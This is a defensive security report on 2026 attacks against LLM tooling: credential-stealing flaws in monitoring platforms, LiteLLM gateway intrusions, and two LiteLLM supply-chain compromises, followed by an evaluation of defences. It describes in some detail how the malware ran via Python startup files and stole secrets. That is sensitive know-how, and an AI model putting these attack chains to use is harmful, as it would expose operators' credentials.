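Miggo Security reported the flaw on December 1, 2025. LangChain fixed its hosted service that month and released a patch for self-hosted installations on December 20. LangSmith now accepts only addresses that the user has approved. LangChain said in its January 7 advisory that it had found no evidence of attacks. The CVE record came on March 4, long after the fix, as with Bleeding Llama.

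*MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported in August that attackers were stealing credentials using CVE-2026-64849, a critical server-side request forgery flaw in the experiment tracker MLflow. In the Langfuse and Opik attacks, the tool sends out a key it already holds, whereas in this one it contacts an internal address and the attacker obtains the information found there. On a cloud machine, that information can include temporary credentials for the owner's cloud account, so MLflow can be worth attacking even if nobody has stored a provider key in it.

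| Tool | What the attacker needs | What sends the request | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langfuse | An account with the "member" role | The Langfuse server | A provider key |
| Opik | Permission to edit provider settings | The Opik server | A provider key |
| LangSmith | A logged-in user who opens a malicious link or page | The user's browser | A session token that lasts five minutes |
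| MLflow | A way to send requests to a vulnerable server | The MLflow server | Credentials from internal addresses |

### The Braintrust breach

An intruder got into an Amazon Web Services account that Braintrust's systems used. Braintrust discovered this on May 4, 2026, after receiving a report of suspicious behaviour, and emailed its customers the next day. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* says that the account probably gave the intruder access to the provider keys that customers had stored.

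In a notice quoted by Paganini, Braintrust confirmed that the incident affected one customer. Three others had reported suspicious spikes in their use of AI providers, which Braintrust was still investigating. It had found no wider exposure, but it told every organization with stored keys about the incident and recommended that all customers replace them.

A Braintrust spokesperson told TechCrunch that there was "no evidence of a breach at this time" (*AI evaluation startup Braintrust confirms breach*). This is hard to reconcile with the notice, which acknowledges unauthorized access to the AWS account and an affected customer, though the spokesperson may have been using "breach" in a narrower sense.

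Jaime Blasco, the chief technology officer of Nudge Security, told SecurityWeek that Braintrust probably stored keys for companies such as Box, Cloudflare, Dropbox, Notion and Stripe. He argued that one such break-in can spread to dozens of customers' provider accounts. This is a fair description of how the platform works, but it isn't evidence that the intruder took or used those companies' keys. In May, the confirmed number of affected customers was still one.

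The spikes in usage suggest why outsiders may notice key theft first. Someone who copies a key from a monitoring platform uses it at the model provider, so the unusual activity shows up in the customer's bill and the provider's logs. The platform may have no record of the key's use after the initial theft. Braintrust planned to record who changes a key and when, which would help customers confirm that they had replaced an exposed key but wouldn't reveal a thief who copies a key without changing it.

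### Attacks on running LiteLLM servers

An attacker who breaks into a monitoring platform gets whatever keys its customers have stored there. A gateway usually belongs to one company, but all of that company's AI traffic may depend on it. Attackers targeted LiteLLM gateways in several ways during 2026.

#### The database flaw

In April, LiteLLM disclosed CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in how the gateway checks whether a caller's key is valid. The gateway looks up the key in its database, but it inserted the caller's text directly into the query instead of passing it as a separate value, as the maintainers explain in The Hacker News' *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure* (2026). An attacker could send a "key" containing database commands, and the database would run them.

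This is SQL injection, one of the oldest flaws in web software. Requiring a login didn't help, because the attack happened during the login check. According to *CVE-2026-42208* (Paganini, 2026), an attacker could read and change the database without a valid key.

The first attempt to exploit the flaw came within 36 hours after it appeared in GitHub's advisory database. In *CVE-2026-42208*, an analysis for Sysdig, Clark found that the attacker targeted the tables containing virtual keys, provider credentials and configuration. Someone who only wanted a machine to mine cryptocurrency would have had little reason to choose those tables.

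A researcher had reported the flaw through LiteLLM's bug bounty, and the project released a fixed version before it published the advisory. Operators could therefore install version 1.83.7 or later as soon as they read the warning, whereas the attacks on Langflow in March began before a fixed version was released. LiteLLM also advised operators to check their database's query history, since the update would not undo an earlier theft.

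An attacker who could only read the database might not have been able to use the provider keys that staff entered through the web interface, because decrypting them also requires the salt key.

#### The intrusion Microsoft investigated

An intruder who runs code on the gateway can collect both the stored keys and the salt key. Microsoft (2026) described such a case in August and thinks the attacker probably got into the LiteLLM server through two flaws. CVE-2026-42271 lets a logged-in user run commands through a feature for testing MCP connections. CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in the Starlette web framework that vLLM also uses, can let a caller reach that feature without logging in.

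The attacker's program first read the gateway's environment variables and picked out provider keys, the master key, passwords and similar values, including the address and password of the gateway's database. It used that login to copy the table of models, which can contain provider keys, and the table of virtual keys, and sent the data out in small pieces. If the salt key was among the environment variables, where operators commonly put it, the attacker could probably decrypt any encrypted provider keys too.

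The attacker also installed cryptocurrency mining software, tried to remove other miners from the machine, and added a login key that could let them return after the operator had patched LiteLLM. Microsoft recommends keeping provider keys in a dedicated secret store instead of environment variables, and blocking outgoing connections except to approved services. Blocking these connections would have made it harder to send out the stolen data. It would also stop a monitoring platform from sending its key to an attacker's base URL.

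Microsoft found that an attacker had altered a server's copy of RAGFlow, a tool that answers questions from a company's documents, to copy each provider key as someone entered it, along with the name of the model. The altered code loaded again whenever RAGFlow restarted, so the attacker could keep collecting keys. The attacker did not install a miner. The usual advice after a break-in is to replace keys, but if the operator enters a new key before removing the altered code, the attacker gets that key too.

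The third server ran Kestra, a workflow tool. The attacker read the environment variables of other containers on the same machine and started a miner. Those variables can hold passwords for unrelated systems. These cases show what attackers do after getting in, but Microsoft doesn't say how many other organizations were affected, so we can't tell how often attackers succeed.

#### Some attackers only want the computer

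On June 12 the security company Darktrace saw a LiteLLM server repeatedly contact known cryptocurrency mining services after downloading a common mining program. The server was a gateway that passed requests to Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, according to Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026). A gateway doesn't need a powerful graphics processor because the models run elsewhere, so it isn't especially good for mining. The attacker may have used this one simply because it was exposed.

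eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that, over 90 days, Wiz recorded sustained attacks on decoy servers imitating LiteLLM, Langflow, Flowise and other AI tools, including attempts to steal credentials and to mine cryptocurrency. Valuable keys explain only some of the attacks on gateways, because miners will use almost any server they can get into.

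### What traces record by default

A developer can often start recording traces by adding a line or two of code. Comet's release notes describe new Opik integrations for software from Cohere, Together AI and Ollama. In each case, the developer wraps the program's connection to the model in an Opik function, and Opik then logs every chat call's messages, response, model name and token count. The messages include whatever the application put in the prompt, such as the shop's order records.

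A company may run its own model with Ollama so that customers' text stays on its own machines. If it connects that model to the hosted version of Opik, the text still goes to Comet, which some companies may not expect.

Monitoring platforms also tend to record more over time, because engineers regard missing detail as a fault. For example, a recent fix by Comet keeps tool calls and the model's "thinking", the intermediate text it writes before answering, in traces of certain models on Amazon Bedrock. This extra detail helps an engineer work out why a chatbot looked up the wrong order, but it may also include private information that never appeared in the reply.

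Tool calls are often the most sensitive part of a trace. Miggo Security lists database queries, customer records and source code among what an intruder could find in LangSmith's traces. LangSmith lets its users mask selected inputs and outputs, but Miggo Security says traces often keep the raw details of each step because engineers need them for debugging. For example, if an application looks up a customer's order, masking the customer's question and the final answer would not hide the order record if it also appears in the lookup step.

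A setting meant to leave data out can also fail. Opik can record the inputs to any function, and developers can name the inputs it should ignore. Comet's release notes include a fix that makes this work for inputs passed as Python keyword arguments. Before the fix, Opik apparently recorded some inputs that developers had told it to ignore. A company that relies on such a setting should check a few stored traces to confirm that the data is missing.

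### What redaction loses

Redaction removes or replaces private details in a trace. It is safest inside the application, before the trace reaches the monitoring platform, as Miggo Security recommends. An intruder who steals a LangSmith session token then can't read those details, because LangSmith never received them. If the platform masks the data after it arrives, the company still has to trust the platform with the original.

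Masking details from an intruder also hides them from engineers and automated graders. Suppose the chatbot tells a customer, "I have refunded £42 for order 5531", but the order cost £24. If the application replaces all numbers with a placeholder, a grader can still judge whether the reply was polite and mentioned a refund, but not whether the amount was correct. An engineer investigating the customer's complaint would also have trouble finding the right trace without the order number.

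Removing whole messages makes a monitoring platform even less useful. According to Comet's release notes, its evaluation software doesn't grade parts of a conversation in which the assistant's reply has no text. A company that blanks out every reply would still have response times and token counts, but it would lose the automated grades, which may be why it bought the platform.

The shop could reduce the loss by replacing each order number with a consistent code, which would let engineers follow one order through several traces without seeing the real number. Anyone who obtained the table linking codes to orders could recover the order numbers, so the shop would have to store that table outside the monitoring platform. The shop could keep the refund amount, since it rarely identifies anyone by itself.

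Free text is harder to clean. A program can find most card numbers and email addresses by their format, but no standard pattern would catch a customer's explanation that a parcel arrived while they were in hospital for an operation. The shop could use another model to find such details, but that model would have to read the original text, so the shop would also need to make sure that nobody recorded a trace of that call.

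## How were LiteLLM's releases compromised twice in 2026?

Attackers can reach many gateways at once by putting malware into a new release, as happened to LiteLLM twice in 2026. The malware stole credentials from machines where people installed those releases. In March, the attackers used a stolen token to upload two malicious versions to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public library from which Python's installer, pip, downloads packages. In October, an attacker got into LiteLLM's GitHub organization and used the project's own release pipeline to build, sign and publish another malicious version.

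| | March 24 | October 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| How the attacker published | Direct upload with a stolen PyPI token | LiteLLM's release pipeline, through stolen GitHub tokens |
| Time on PyPI | About two and a half hours | One hour and 43 minutes |
| Downloads | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official container images | Clean | Malicious |
| Known victims | Stolen data linked to over 2,500 organizations | None publicly confirmed by October 26 |

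Both attacks could reach many companies. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports that LiteLLM is in 36% of the cloud environments in its data. Some of those companies may not know they have it, because other packages install it automatically.

### March: from a security scanner to PyPI

The March attack started with Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known vulnerabilities in code and container images. Many projects run Trivy in their pipelines, where it may be able to read the secrets used to publish their software.

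Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* traces the chain of attacks back to late February, when someone exploited a misconfigured GitHub workflow (an automated job) in Trivy's repository and stole an access token. Aqua Security disclosed this on March 1 and began replacing its credentials. But it did not replace them all at once, and the attackers may have seen some of the new ones.

On March 19 a criminal group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to change the Trivy add-on for GitHub pipelines. Projects usually select an add-on's version by its tag, a label that the owner can move to different code. TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 tags to malicious code that copied secrets from the memory of the machine running the pipeline. The code then ran the usual scan, so the output looked normal.

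Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy without a fixed version and exposed secrets including LiteLLM's token for publishing to PyPI. On March 24, the attackers used that token to upload version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52 UTC, without needing to change LiteLLM's source code on GitHub.

#### What the startup file did

The two versions started the malware differently. In 1.82.7, the malware was in the gateway server's code and ran only when a program imported that code (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). Version 1.82.8 added a startup file, `litellm_init.pth`.

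Each time Python starts, it reads every `.pth` file in the folder that holds installed packages. These files normally list extra folders where Python should look for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`. After someone installed 1.82.8, every Python program on the machine therefore started the malware, even if it didn't use LiteLLM. Python's developers have discussed removing this feature but have kept it because legitimate packages depend on it.

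The malware collected login keys for other servers, cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the provider keys in the machine's environment variables. If it found Amazon credentials, it used them to request more secrets from Amazon's secret store. Keeping secrets in a secret store therefore gave limited protection if the infected machine had permission to read them. On Kubernetes, the malware tried to install itself on every machine in the cluster. It encrypted what it had collected and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, which looks like a LiteLLM address but belonged to the attackers. It also installed a backdoor that checked about every 50 minutes for new programs to run.

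A bug exposed the malware. The startup file launched a second Python process to steal data, but that process also read the startup file and launched another one. The processes multiplied until the machine ran out of memory. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) calls this an accidental fork bomb, a program that endlessly copies itself.

Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, found the malware while testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor. The plugin had installed LiteLLM because one of its dependencies required it. Trend Micro thinks the malware could have run unnoticed for days or weeks if the bug hadn't crashed machines. That's a guess, but the people who found the malware were alerted by the crashes, not by a security tool detecting the theft.

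The attackers also tried to slow the response. Proulx (2026), writing for Boost Security, found that they used a hijacked maintainer account to silence the public warning, deface repositories and expose 70 of the company's private repositories within minutes.

#### How long the packages were available

Published figures for how long the compromised releases were online range from 40 minutes to five and a half hours. LiteLLM's executives gave the 40-minute figure in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* gives a matching time of about 11:25 UTC for PyPI's quarantine, which stops further installations. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a total of two hours and 32 minutes. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts the quarantine at about 13:38,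 roughly three hours after the first upload. Xygeni's figure of five and a half hours runs until PyPI deleted the files at around 16:00, well after the quarantine.

PyPI's figure of 152 minutes is the most credible. PyPI carried out the quarantine itself, and it received the first report 79 minutes after the upload, so a quarantine after 40 minutes would have come before that report. The number of downloads also supports PyPI's figure. People and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute across all versions. The 119,000 malicious downloads would average nearly 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes, compared with about 780 a minute, or 46% of the normal rate, over 152 minutes. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations were fetching whatever version was newest.

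#### Who was affected

Download counts can overstate the number of victims, since one company's automated tests can download a package hundreds of times a day. The best evidence about victims came on August 11, when the security company CloudSEK published an analysis of stolen data that the attackers had left in public. *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) reports that the data covered more than 2,500 organizations and around 434,000 build pipelines, and press reports named NVIDIA, Samsung and Cisco among the organizations.

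The pipeline figure is more than three times the number of downloads, so the pipelines can't all have downloaded LiteLLM from PyPI that morning. Some may have received a copy from a company's own package cache. The data may also include secrets stolen through Trivy, because TeamPCP used the same encryption key and file names in both attacks. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, writes more cautiously that the releases "may have exposed" these organizations' credentials. An organization's presence in the data doesn't show that anyone used its credentials to break in.

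Martin reports that Australian police have since charged two men alleged to be members of TeamPCP.

### What LiteLLM changed after March

On March 30 LiteLLM announced a new release system, CI/CD v2. Penligent, a security company, lists its main features:

- LiteLLM tests its code and publishes it in separate, isolated environments, so a compromised scanner in the tests should not be able to reach publishing credentials.
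- It publishes to PyPI through trusted publishing, which needs no permanent token.
- Nobody can move the Docker tag of a released version to a different image.
- LiteLLM signs its container images.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), version 1.83.0 came from this new pipeline, and the company also hired Veria Labs to audit the gateway's code and started a bug bounty. Such an audit can find flaws in the product, but it wouldn't necessarily cover the company's GitHub accounts or internal tools.

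The new pipeline was a sensible response to the March compromise. It addressed the exposed token, the lack of separation and the risk that someone could replace an old image, but it did less to protect against an attacker who could act as one of LiteLLM's engineers.

### October: from a forgotten key to the release pipeline

The October attack depended on a mistake LiteLLM made on May 27. Jensen and Wang (2026) explain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that someone published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool, the LiteLLM Agent Platform, in a public repository. The company noticed quickly, overwrote the change and decided which exposed keys it needed to revoke. But it failed to revoke the master key, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it.

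The Agent Platform was an experimental system in which AI agents wrote code and proposed changes on GitHub. This required a GitHub token, and LiteLLM had used a personal token belonging to an owner of its GitHub organization. An agent that needed to propose changes therefore had a credential that could change any repository and its security settings. LiteLLM could instead have created a separate account with permission only to propose changes.

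On October 10, 136 days after the key was published, the attacker used it to enter the Agent Platform and take the owner's GitHub token. Two-factor authentication didn't help because GitHub issues this kind of token after a two-factor login and doesn't ask for the second factor again when someone uses the token for sensitive actions.

The attacker then added workflows to LiteLLM's internal repositories that sent out any secrets the workflows could access. This gave the attacker access to several internal systems and similar tokens for two engineers with maintainer privileges. On those systems, the attacker looked mainly for keys to AI models. On October 13, according to PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), someone registered `litellm.dev`, where the malware would send stolen data.

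LiteLLM kept its release instructions in a separate repository with strict approval rules. The attacker first proposed a change that would make the pipeline fetch its source code from a malicious repository, but could not get the approval needed to merge it. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change directly. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the malicious repository was `Berri-AI/litellm`, while the real one is `BerriAI/litellm`.

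The attacker still needed approval for the release. Normally, an engineer starts a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, approves it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish updates and fixes more often, so any second engineer could approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

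The pipeline published the malware to PyPI and two container image registries. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00 UTC. Removing the Docker Hub images took longest because staff had to wake the people with access.

| Where | Malicious from (UTC) | Until |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:39 | 13:23 |
| GitHub's container registry | 11:46 | 13:51 |
| Docker Hub | 11:46 | 14:20 |

#### What version 1.107.0 did

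The October malware also ran whenever Python started. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports three extra files. `cook.pth` contained only the instruction `import cook`, which loaded the credential stealer in `cook.py`. The third file, `sitecustomize.py`, which Python also runs automatically at startup, started a backdoor that reran the stealer every hour and downloaded more code.

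This malware was better suited to attacking gateways than the March malware. If it found the address of a LiteLLM database, it copied the tables that hold provider keys. It also collected credentials for AI coding tools such as Claude, Codex and Cursor.

Because pip is a Python program, an operator who used it to install a safe version would first run the malware again. PyTorchKR therefore advises operators to delete the malicious files before using pip, and Cornelißen recommends rebuilding the whole environment. Either way, operators also have to replace every secret that the machine could reach.

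Wiz got the figure of 49,000 downloads from a public tool for PyPI statistics. PyTorchKR points out that the figure includes downloads by mirrors and automated build systems, so the number of infected machines was probably much lower. But the figure excludes the container images, which were available on Docker Hub for longer than the package was on PyPI. Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise registry were not affected.

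#### Why the earlier changes did not suffice

One account could disable both the review requirement and the release approval, so the two controls were not really independent. LiteLLM said in its initial report that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls", but Jensen and Wang later acknowledged that someone with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed the approval rule without the other two tokens. They think the attacker used several identities mainly to attract less attention in the logs.

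Relaxing the approval rule made the attack easier, but keeping it might only have delayed the attacker. A stronger arrangement would put the final approval where an owner of the GitHub organization can't change it. The physical device in the office could have served this purpose only if the owner's account couldn't remove it from the process.

Revoking the master key in May would have stopped this attack before the attacker gained GitHub access. A less powerful token in the Agent Platform would have limited what the attacker could do with the key. Both changes fall outside the release pipeline, which may be why the reforms after March didn't include them.

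LiteLLM responded in October by removing every account from its GitHub organization except one it could trust, and by revoking tokens across its internal systems and suppliers. Its investigators corrected their early belief that the stolen tokens had come from the logs of an exposed LiteLLM server, but some news reports from the first two days still give that explanation.

### Which defences would have worked?

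The most effective defences against both attacks were simple ones that users could set up themselves. Confirming where a release came from would have helped more in March than in October.

| Defence | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Exact versions with hashes | Blocks the malware | Blocks the malware |
| Three-day wait before updates | Blocks the malware | Blocks the malware |
| Trusted publishing | Leaves no permanent PyPI token to steal | Does not help |
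| Signed container images | Irrelevant, as LiteLLM's images were clean | Does not help |
| Provenance record | Would be missing | Would probably look valid |
| Comparison with the public source code | Reveals the added code | Reveals it among harmless differences |

#### Pinning versions with hashes

Pinning means telling the installer to use an exact version. A developer can record `litellm==1.82.6` together with the file's hash, or fingerprint, and run pip with `--require-hashes`. Pip then hashes each file it downloads and won't install one that doesn't match.

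Projects normally keep these entries in a lock file, which also covers indirect dependencies. LiteLLM was one in McMahon's case, because another package brought it in. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` records only names and versions, so its output isn't a secure lock file.

A lock file made before either attack would have kept the malicious versions out. In March, the build for LiteLLM's own container image used pinned dependencies and did not pick up the malicious packages, according to LiteLLM's statement at the time. But pinning would not have protected a developer who updated the lock file at noon on October 21, because the file would have recorded the malware's hash and pip would then have installed it.

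The same idea applies to containers and pipeline add-ons, but a version label is not always enough. In October the attacker moved Docker tags such as `latest` and `main-stable` to the malicious image. LiteLLM's rule against changing version tags did not prevent this, because `latest` is supposed to move and `v1.107.0` was a new tag. An operator who had specified an older image by its digest would have been safe.

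PyPI recommends identifying an add-on by its commit hash, which always refers to the same code. If LiteLLM had done this with a clean version of Trivy, its pipeline would not have run the malicious one in March. Naming a particular Trivy tag would not have been enough, because TeamPCP had moved nearly all of the tags to malicious code.

#### Waiting before updating

A waiting period, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown, makes the installer ignore very recent releases. In uv, an alternative to pip, the setting `exclude-newer = "P3D"` excludes releases less than three days old. PyPI announced a similar setting for pip 26.1. Unlike a lock file, a cooldown can protect a developer who installs a package for the first time or asks for the newest version.

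Both malicious releases were gone from PyPI within three hours, so waiting even one day before installing new releases would have been enough to avoid them. But a delay works only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime. The March malware was discovered because it crashed machines, and a better-written version might have gone unnoticed through a three-day delay. Researchers help PyPI by scanning new packages, so a delay doesn't rely entirely on less careful users getting infected.

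The main drawback of cooldowns is that they delay important security fixes. Attackers tried to exploit LiteLLM's database flaw within 36 hours, so an operator who always waited three days could have been too slow. PyPI recommends combining cooldowns with a vulnerability scanner and letting urgent fixes through. The update tools Dependabot and Renovate let these fixes through by default. An operator still has to judge whether a new release is really a security fix, because an attacker could describe malware as one.

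A cooldown set in pip or uv also has no effect on container images, so someone who restarted a server with the `latest` tag on October 21 could still have received the malware.

#### Trusted publishing

An ordinary PyPI token works like a password. Anyone who has it can upload a package from any computer until the owner revokes it. Trusted publishing replaces it with a check of which workflow is asking to publish:

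1. The maintainer registers a particular GitHub repository and workflow with PyPI.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed, short-lived statement of its identity.
3. PyPI verifies GitHub's signature and compares the identity with the registered one.
4. If they match, PyPI issues an upload token that soon expires.

If LiteLLM had used this system in March, its pipeline would not have contained a permanent PyPI token for the malicious scanner to steal. But if the scanner had run in a job with permission to publish, it could still have requested a short-lived token and used it immediately. LiteLLM now separates testing from publishing, which closes this gap.

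In October the attacker used the registered workflow, so PyPI had no reason to refuse the upload. This contradicts *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), an article from Mozilla.ai, which offers a competing gateway. The article argues that trusted publishing prevents a compromised developer account from publishing a malicious package, but this is true only if the account can't change or run the publishing workflow. PyPI suggests requiring a person to approve each release. LiteLLM required this, but the attacker controlled enough accounts to approve the release.

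Trusted publishing is still worth using because it removes a kind of credential that attackers can steal and keep for months, but it moves much of the risk from the PyPI account to the GitHub account. About 45,000 projects had adopted it by November 2025, according to CryptoSlate.

#### Signing

LiteLLM signs its container images with Cosign. Users can check the signature to detect an image that someone altered after signing or published without access to the signing key.

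The March attackers did not tamper with LiteLLM's container images, so signing those images would not have affected the malicious packages on PyPI. In October, the real pipeline signed the malicious image, so an operator who checked the signature before installing would have found it valid.

LiteLLM replaced the signing key on October 23. According to LiteLLM's updates, the change that added the new key apparently did not appear as verified on GitHub until October 30. Until then, users had to decide whether to trust a new key from a project whose GitHub accounts an attacker had just controlled. Publishing a key's fingerprint through a separate channel makes that decision easier.

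In November LiteLLM switched to keyless signing. The pipeline now signs with a temporary key and a short-lived certificate that identifies the workflow, so the project no longer has a permanent signing key to protect. But an attacker who can run the workflow could still get a valid signature, as the October attacker did.

#### Would a provenance record have looked valid?

A provenance record can identify a package's source code, its hash, and the workflow and service that built it. PyPI supports these records, which it calls digital attestations. According to PyPI, they help users notice a release that did not come through the project's usual workflow.

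In March the attackers uploaded the packages directly, so they could not have produced a genuine record showing that LiteLLM's pipeline had built them. But a missing record would not have stood out, because LiteLLM had not yet adopted trusted publishing and did not normally publish such records. Even if it had, users would have needed an installer or a company policy that rejected packages without one.

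A record for the October release would probably have passed the usual checks. Its signature would have been genuine, its hash would have matched the malicious file, and it would have identified LiteLLM's real release workflow, because that workflow ran. Cornelißen notes that the release's signature and origin looked correct for this reason.

The record might have shown that the source code came from the wrong repository. LiteLLM keeps its source code and its releases in separate repositories, and the attacker changed the address from which the release workflow fetched the source. A record that listed only the release repository would have looked normal, but one that also listed every source the workflow downloaded would have included `Berri-AI/litellm`. A person might easily have missed the extra hyphen, but a program that allowed only `BerriAI/litellm` could have rejected the package.

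Provenance would have been more useful after the attack. It would have accurately recorded how the pipeline built a malicious package, and investigators could have used that record to find the exact release run and the change to the release repository.

#### The SLSA build levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation for describing how far users can trust a build. Its build levels mostly concern how hard it is to forge a provenance record:

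| Build level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | The package has a provenance record |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing keys away from the build steps |

At Level 1, a developer could write a false record. Level 2 makes this harder because a separate service signs the record. Level 3 is meant to prevent even a malicious build step, such as a compromised scanner like Trivy, from forging the signature.

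If LiteLLM had met Level 2 before March, users who rejected packages without a valid record would have rejected versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Level 3 would have added protection if the attackers had tried to forge a record from inside the pipeline.

Even a perfect Level 3 build would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker gave the build service malicious source code. The service could have built that code securely and described it accurately, so the attacker didn't need to forge anything or interfere with the service. The build levels do not measure whether the code is safe or whether the right people approved it.

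SLSA's separate source track covers the rules that control changes to code, such as requiring a second reviewer. This is closer to what failed in October. LiteLLM had strict review rules on its release repository, but the attacker turned them off with the owner's token. A user would have needed evidence that the rules were in force when the change was made, not only that the project normally had them.

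#### Comparing the package with its source

Someone can also download a package and compare it with the project's public code. This would have worked in March, when the malware was in the packages on PyPI but not in the code on GitHub. It could also have worked in October, because LiteLLM's public repository never contained the malware.

Singh made this comparison for 1.107.0. In the source archive on PyPI, the only trace of the malware was one added line, `data = "cook"`, in a build settings file. The line set the build tool to copy in a folder called `cook`, but the attacker had left that folder out of the archive. The finished packages, which most users install, listed the three extra files. Anyone checking only the source archive could have overlooked the added line because it seems harmless by itself.

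Other differences were innocent. The public tag for 1.107.0 pointed to code whose settings file gave the version as 1.108.0, and the archive matched a later commit. Four other settings files differed from the public code, but LiteLLM's legitimate releases had the same changes. An automatic comparison would have flagged safe versions too, and users might have learned to ignore it. LiteLLM could make the check much more useful by building each release from the exact code under its public tag.

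## Do these tools trail ordinary DevOps software, and why?

LLM application tools probably have less secure default settings than today's DevOps software, but there is no good evidence that their code is worse or that their developers fix flaws more slowly. The gap in defaults may exist mostly because the tools are newer. Popular databases and build servers also went years without requiring a login, and some took longer to change than Langflow did.

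Intruder makes the strongest claim that these tools are less secure than other software, in an article it contributed to The Hacker News. After looking at about a million exposed services, the company concluded that AI infrastructure was more vulnerable, exposed and misconfigured than "any other software we've ever investigated". It also tested some of the applications in a lab and repeatedly found fixed passwords in setup examples and programs running with full administrative rights. Within a couple of days, it found a way to run arbitrary code in one popular project.

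Intruder gives no figures for the other software, so nobody else can check the comparison. It picked the lab applications because they seemed to need a closer look, so they may be worse than AI tools in general. The article also ends by recommending Intruder's own scanning service. The opinion of people who test software for a living is still some evidence, especially about missing logins, which other scans also found, but it doesn't show how large the gap is.

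### Scores for development practices

Scorecard, a free program from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), is the closest thing to a common measure of security practices. It runs 18 checks on a project's public repository, such as whether someone reviews each change, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 10.

In 2023 the security company Rezilion ran Scorecard on the 50 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub. The average was 4.6, which Rezilion called "low by any standard", according to Help Net Security's *Popular generative AI projects pose serious security threat*. Other results make that doubtful:

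| Projects | Number scored | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Popular generative AI projects, 2023 | 50 | 4.6 (mean) |
| LangChain, August 2025 | 1 | 5.5 |
| LangChain's core package, May 2026 | 1 | 6.4 |
| Projects included in Wolfi, a Linux distribution | 1,511 | 5.4 (mean) |
| Apache Software Foundation projects | 2,575 | 3.9 (median) |
| Research software | 5,937 | 2.9 (median) |

DiMarco reports the Wolfi average in *Wolfi's upstream security inspection* and adds that open-source projects have typically scored between four and six. Kalu, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security*, scored the research software and used Apache's projects as an example of well-resourced open source. The AI projects of 2023 scored a little lower than Wolfi's and somewhat higher than Apache's. But the two ordinary groups, Wolfi and Apache, differ by 1.5 points,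 nearly twice the gap between the AI projects and Wolfi. The studies also mix means with medians and probably used different versions of Scorecard, so the table can't reliably rank the groups.

LangChain's scores from Ecosyste.ms and DepScope are about average or better. Its popularity may partly explain this. DiMarco found that a project with 100 times as many GitHub stars scores about one point higher on average, and LangChain has more than 134,000 stars.

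By the same reasoning, Rezilion's projects did poorly for software with an average of nearly 16,000 stars, but their average age was under four months. Scorecard's check for whether a project is maintained is valid only for projects older than 90 days, according to *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026). Auto-GPT, an early program for running AI agents, scored 3.7 when it was less than three months old, as Security Boulevard's *The Risk of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) reports. Some of these scores may reflect a project's age more than its developers' habits.

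Scorecard also can't assess default settings, because it examines how developers manage their code and doesn't install the product. A score wouldn't reflect that Langflow logs strangers in as superusers by default. LangChain got its 5.5 four months before its developers disclosed the serialization flaw. OpenSSF doesn't intend Scorecard as a definitive report, and suggests that users check for the particular practices they need instead of relying on the total score.

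### The dependencies of 52 models

The most direct attempt at a comparison covers 890 vulnerabilities in the packages that 52 open-source LLMs depend on. The vulnerabilities had existed for a median of 56.2 months before disclosure, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of 698 Python packages of all kinds.

The paper suggests that packages used with LLMs get less scrutiny. But three packages account for 71% of the vulnerabilities, and two of them aren't specific to LLMs: Django, a web framework, and Ansible, a DevOps tool for configuring servers. A flaw that went unnoticed in Ansible is therefore counted as a flaw in LLM software, even though Ansible is the kind of tool that LLM software supposedly trails. The third package, the machine-learning library TensorFlow, had 200 of the 239 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2021, so one project's habits could have shifted the median considerably.

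A median of 56 months is also longer than most LLM tools had existed. vLLM was a little over two years old in mid-2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, so its own flaws could not have gone unnoticed for that long. The figure describes the older software underneath these models. It is a reason to watch dependencies, but it doesn't show that the developers of LangChain or vLLM are careless.

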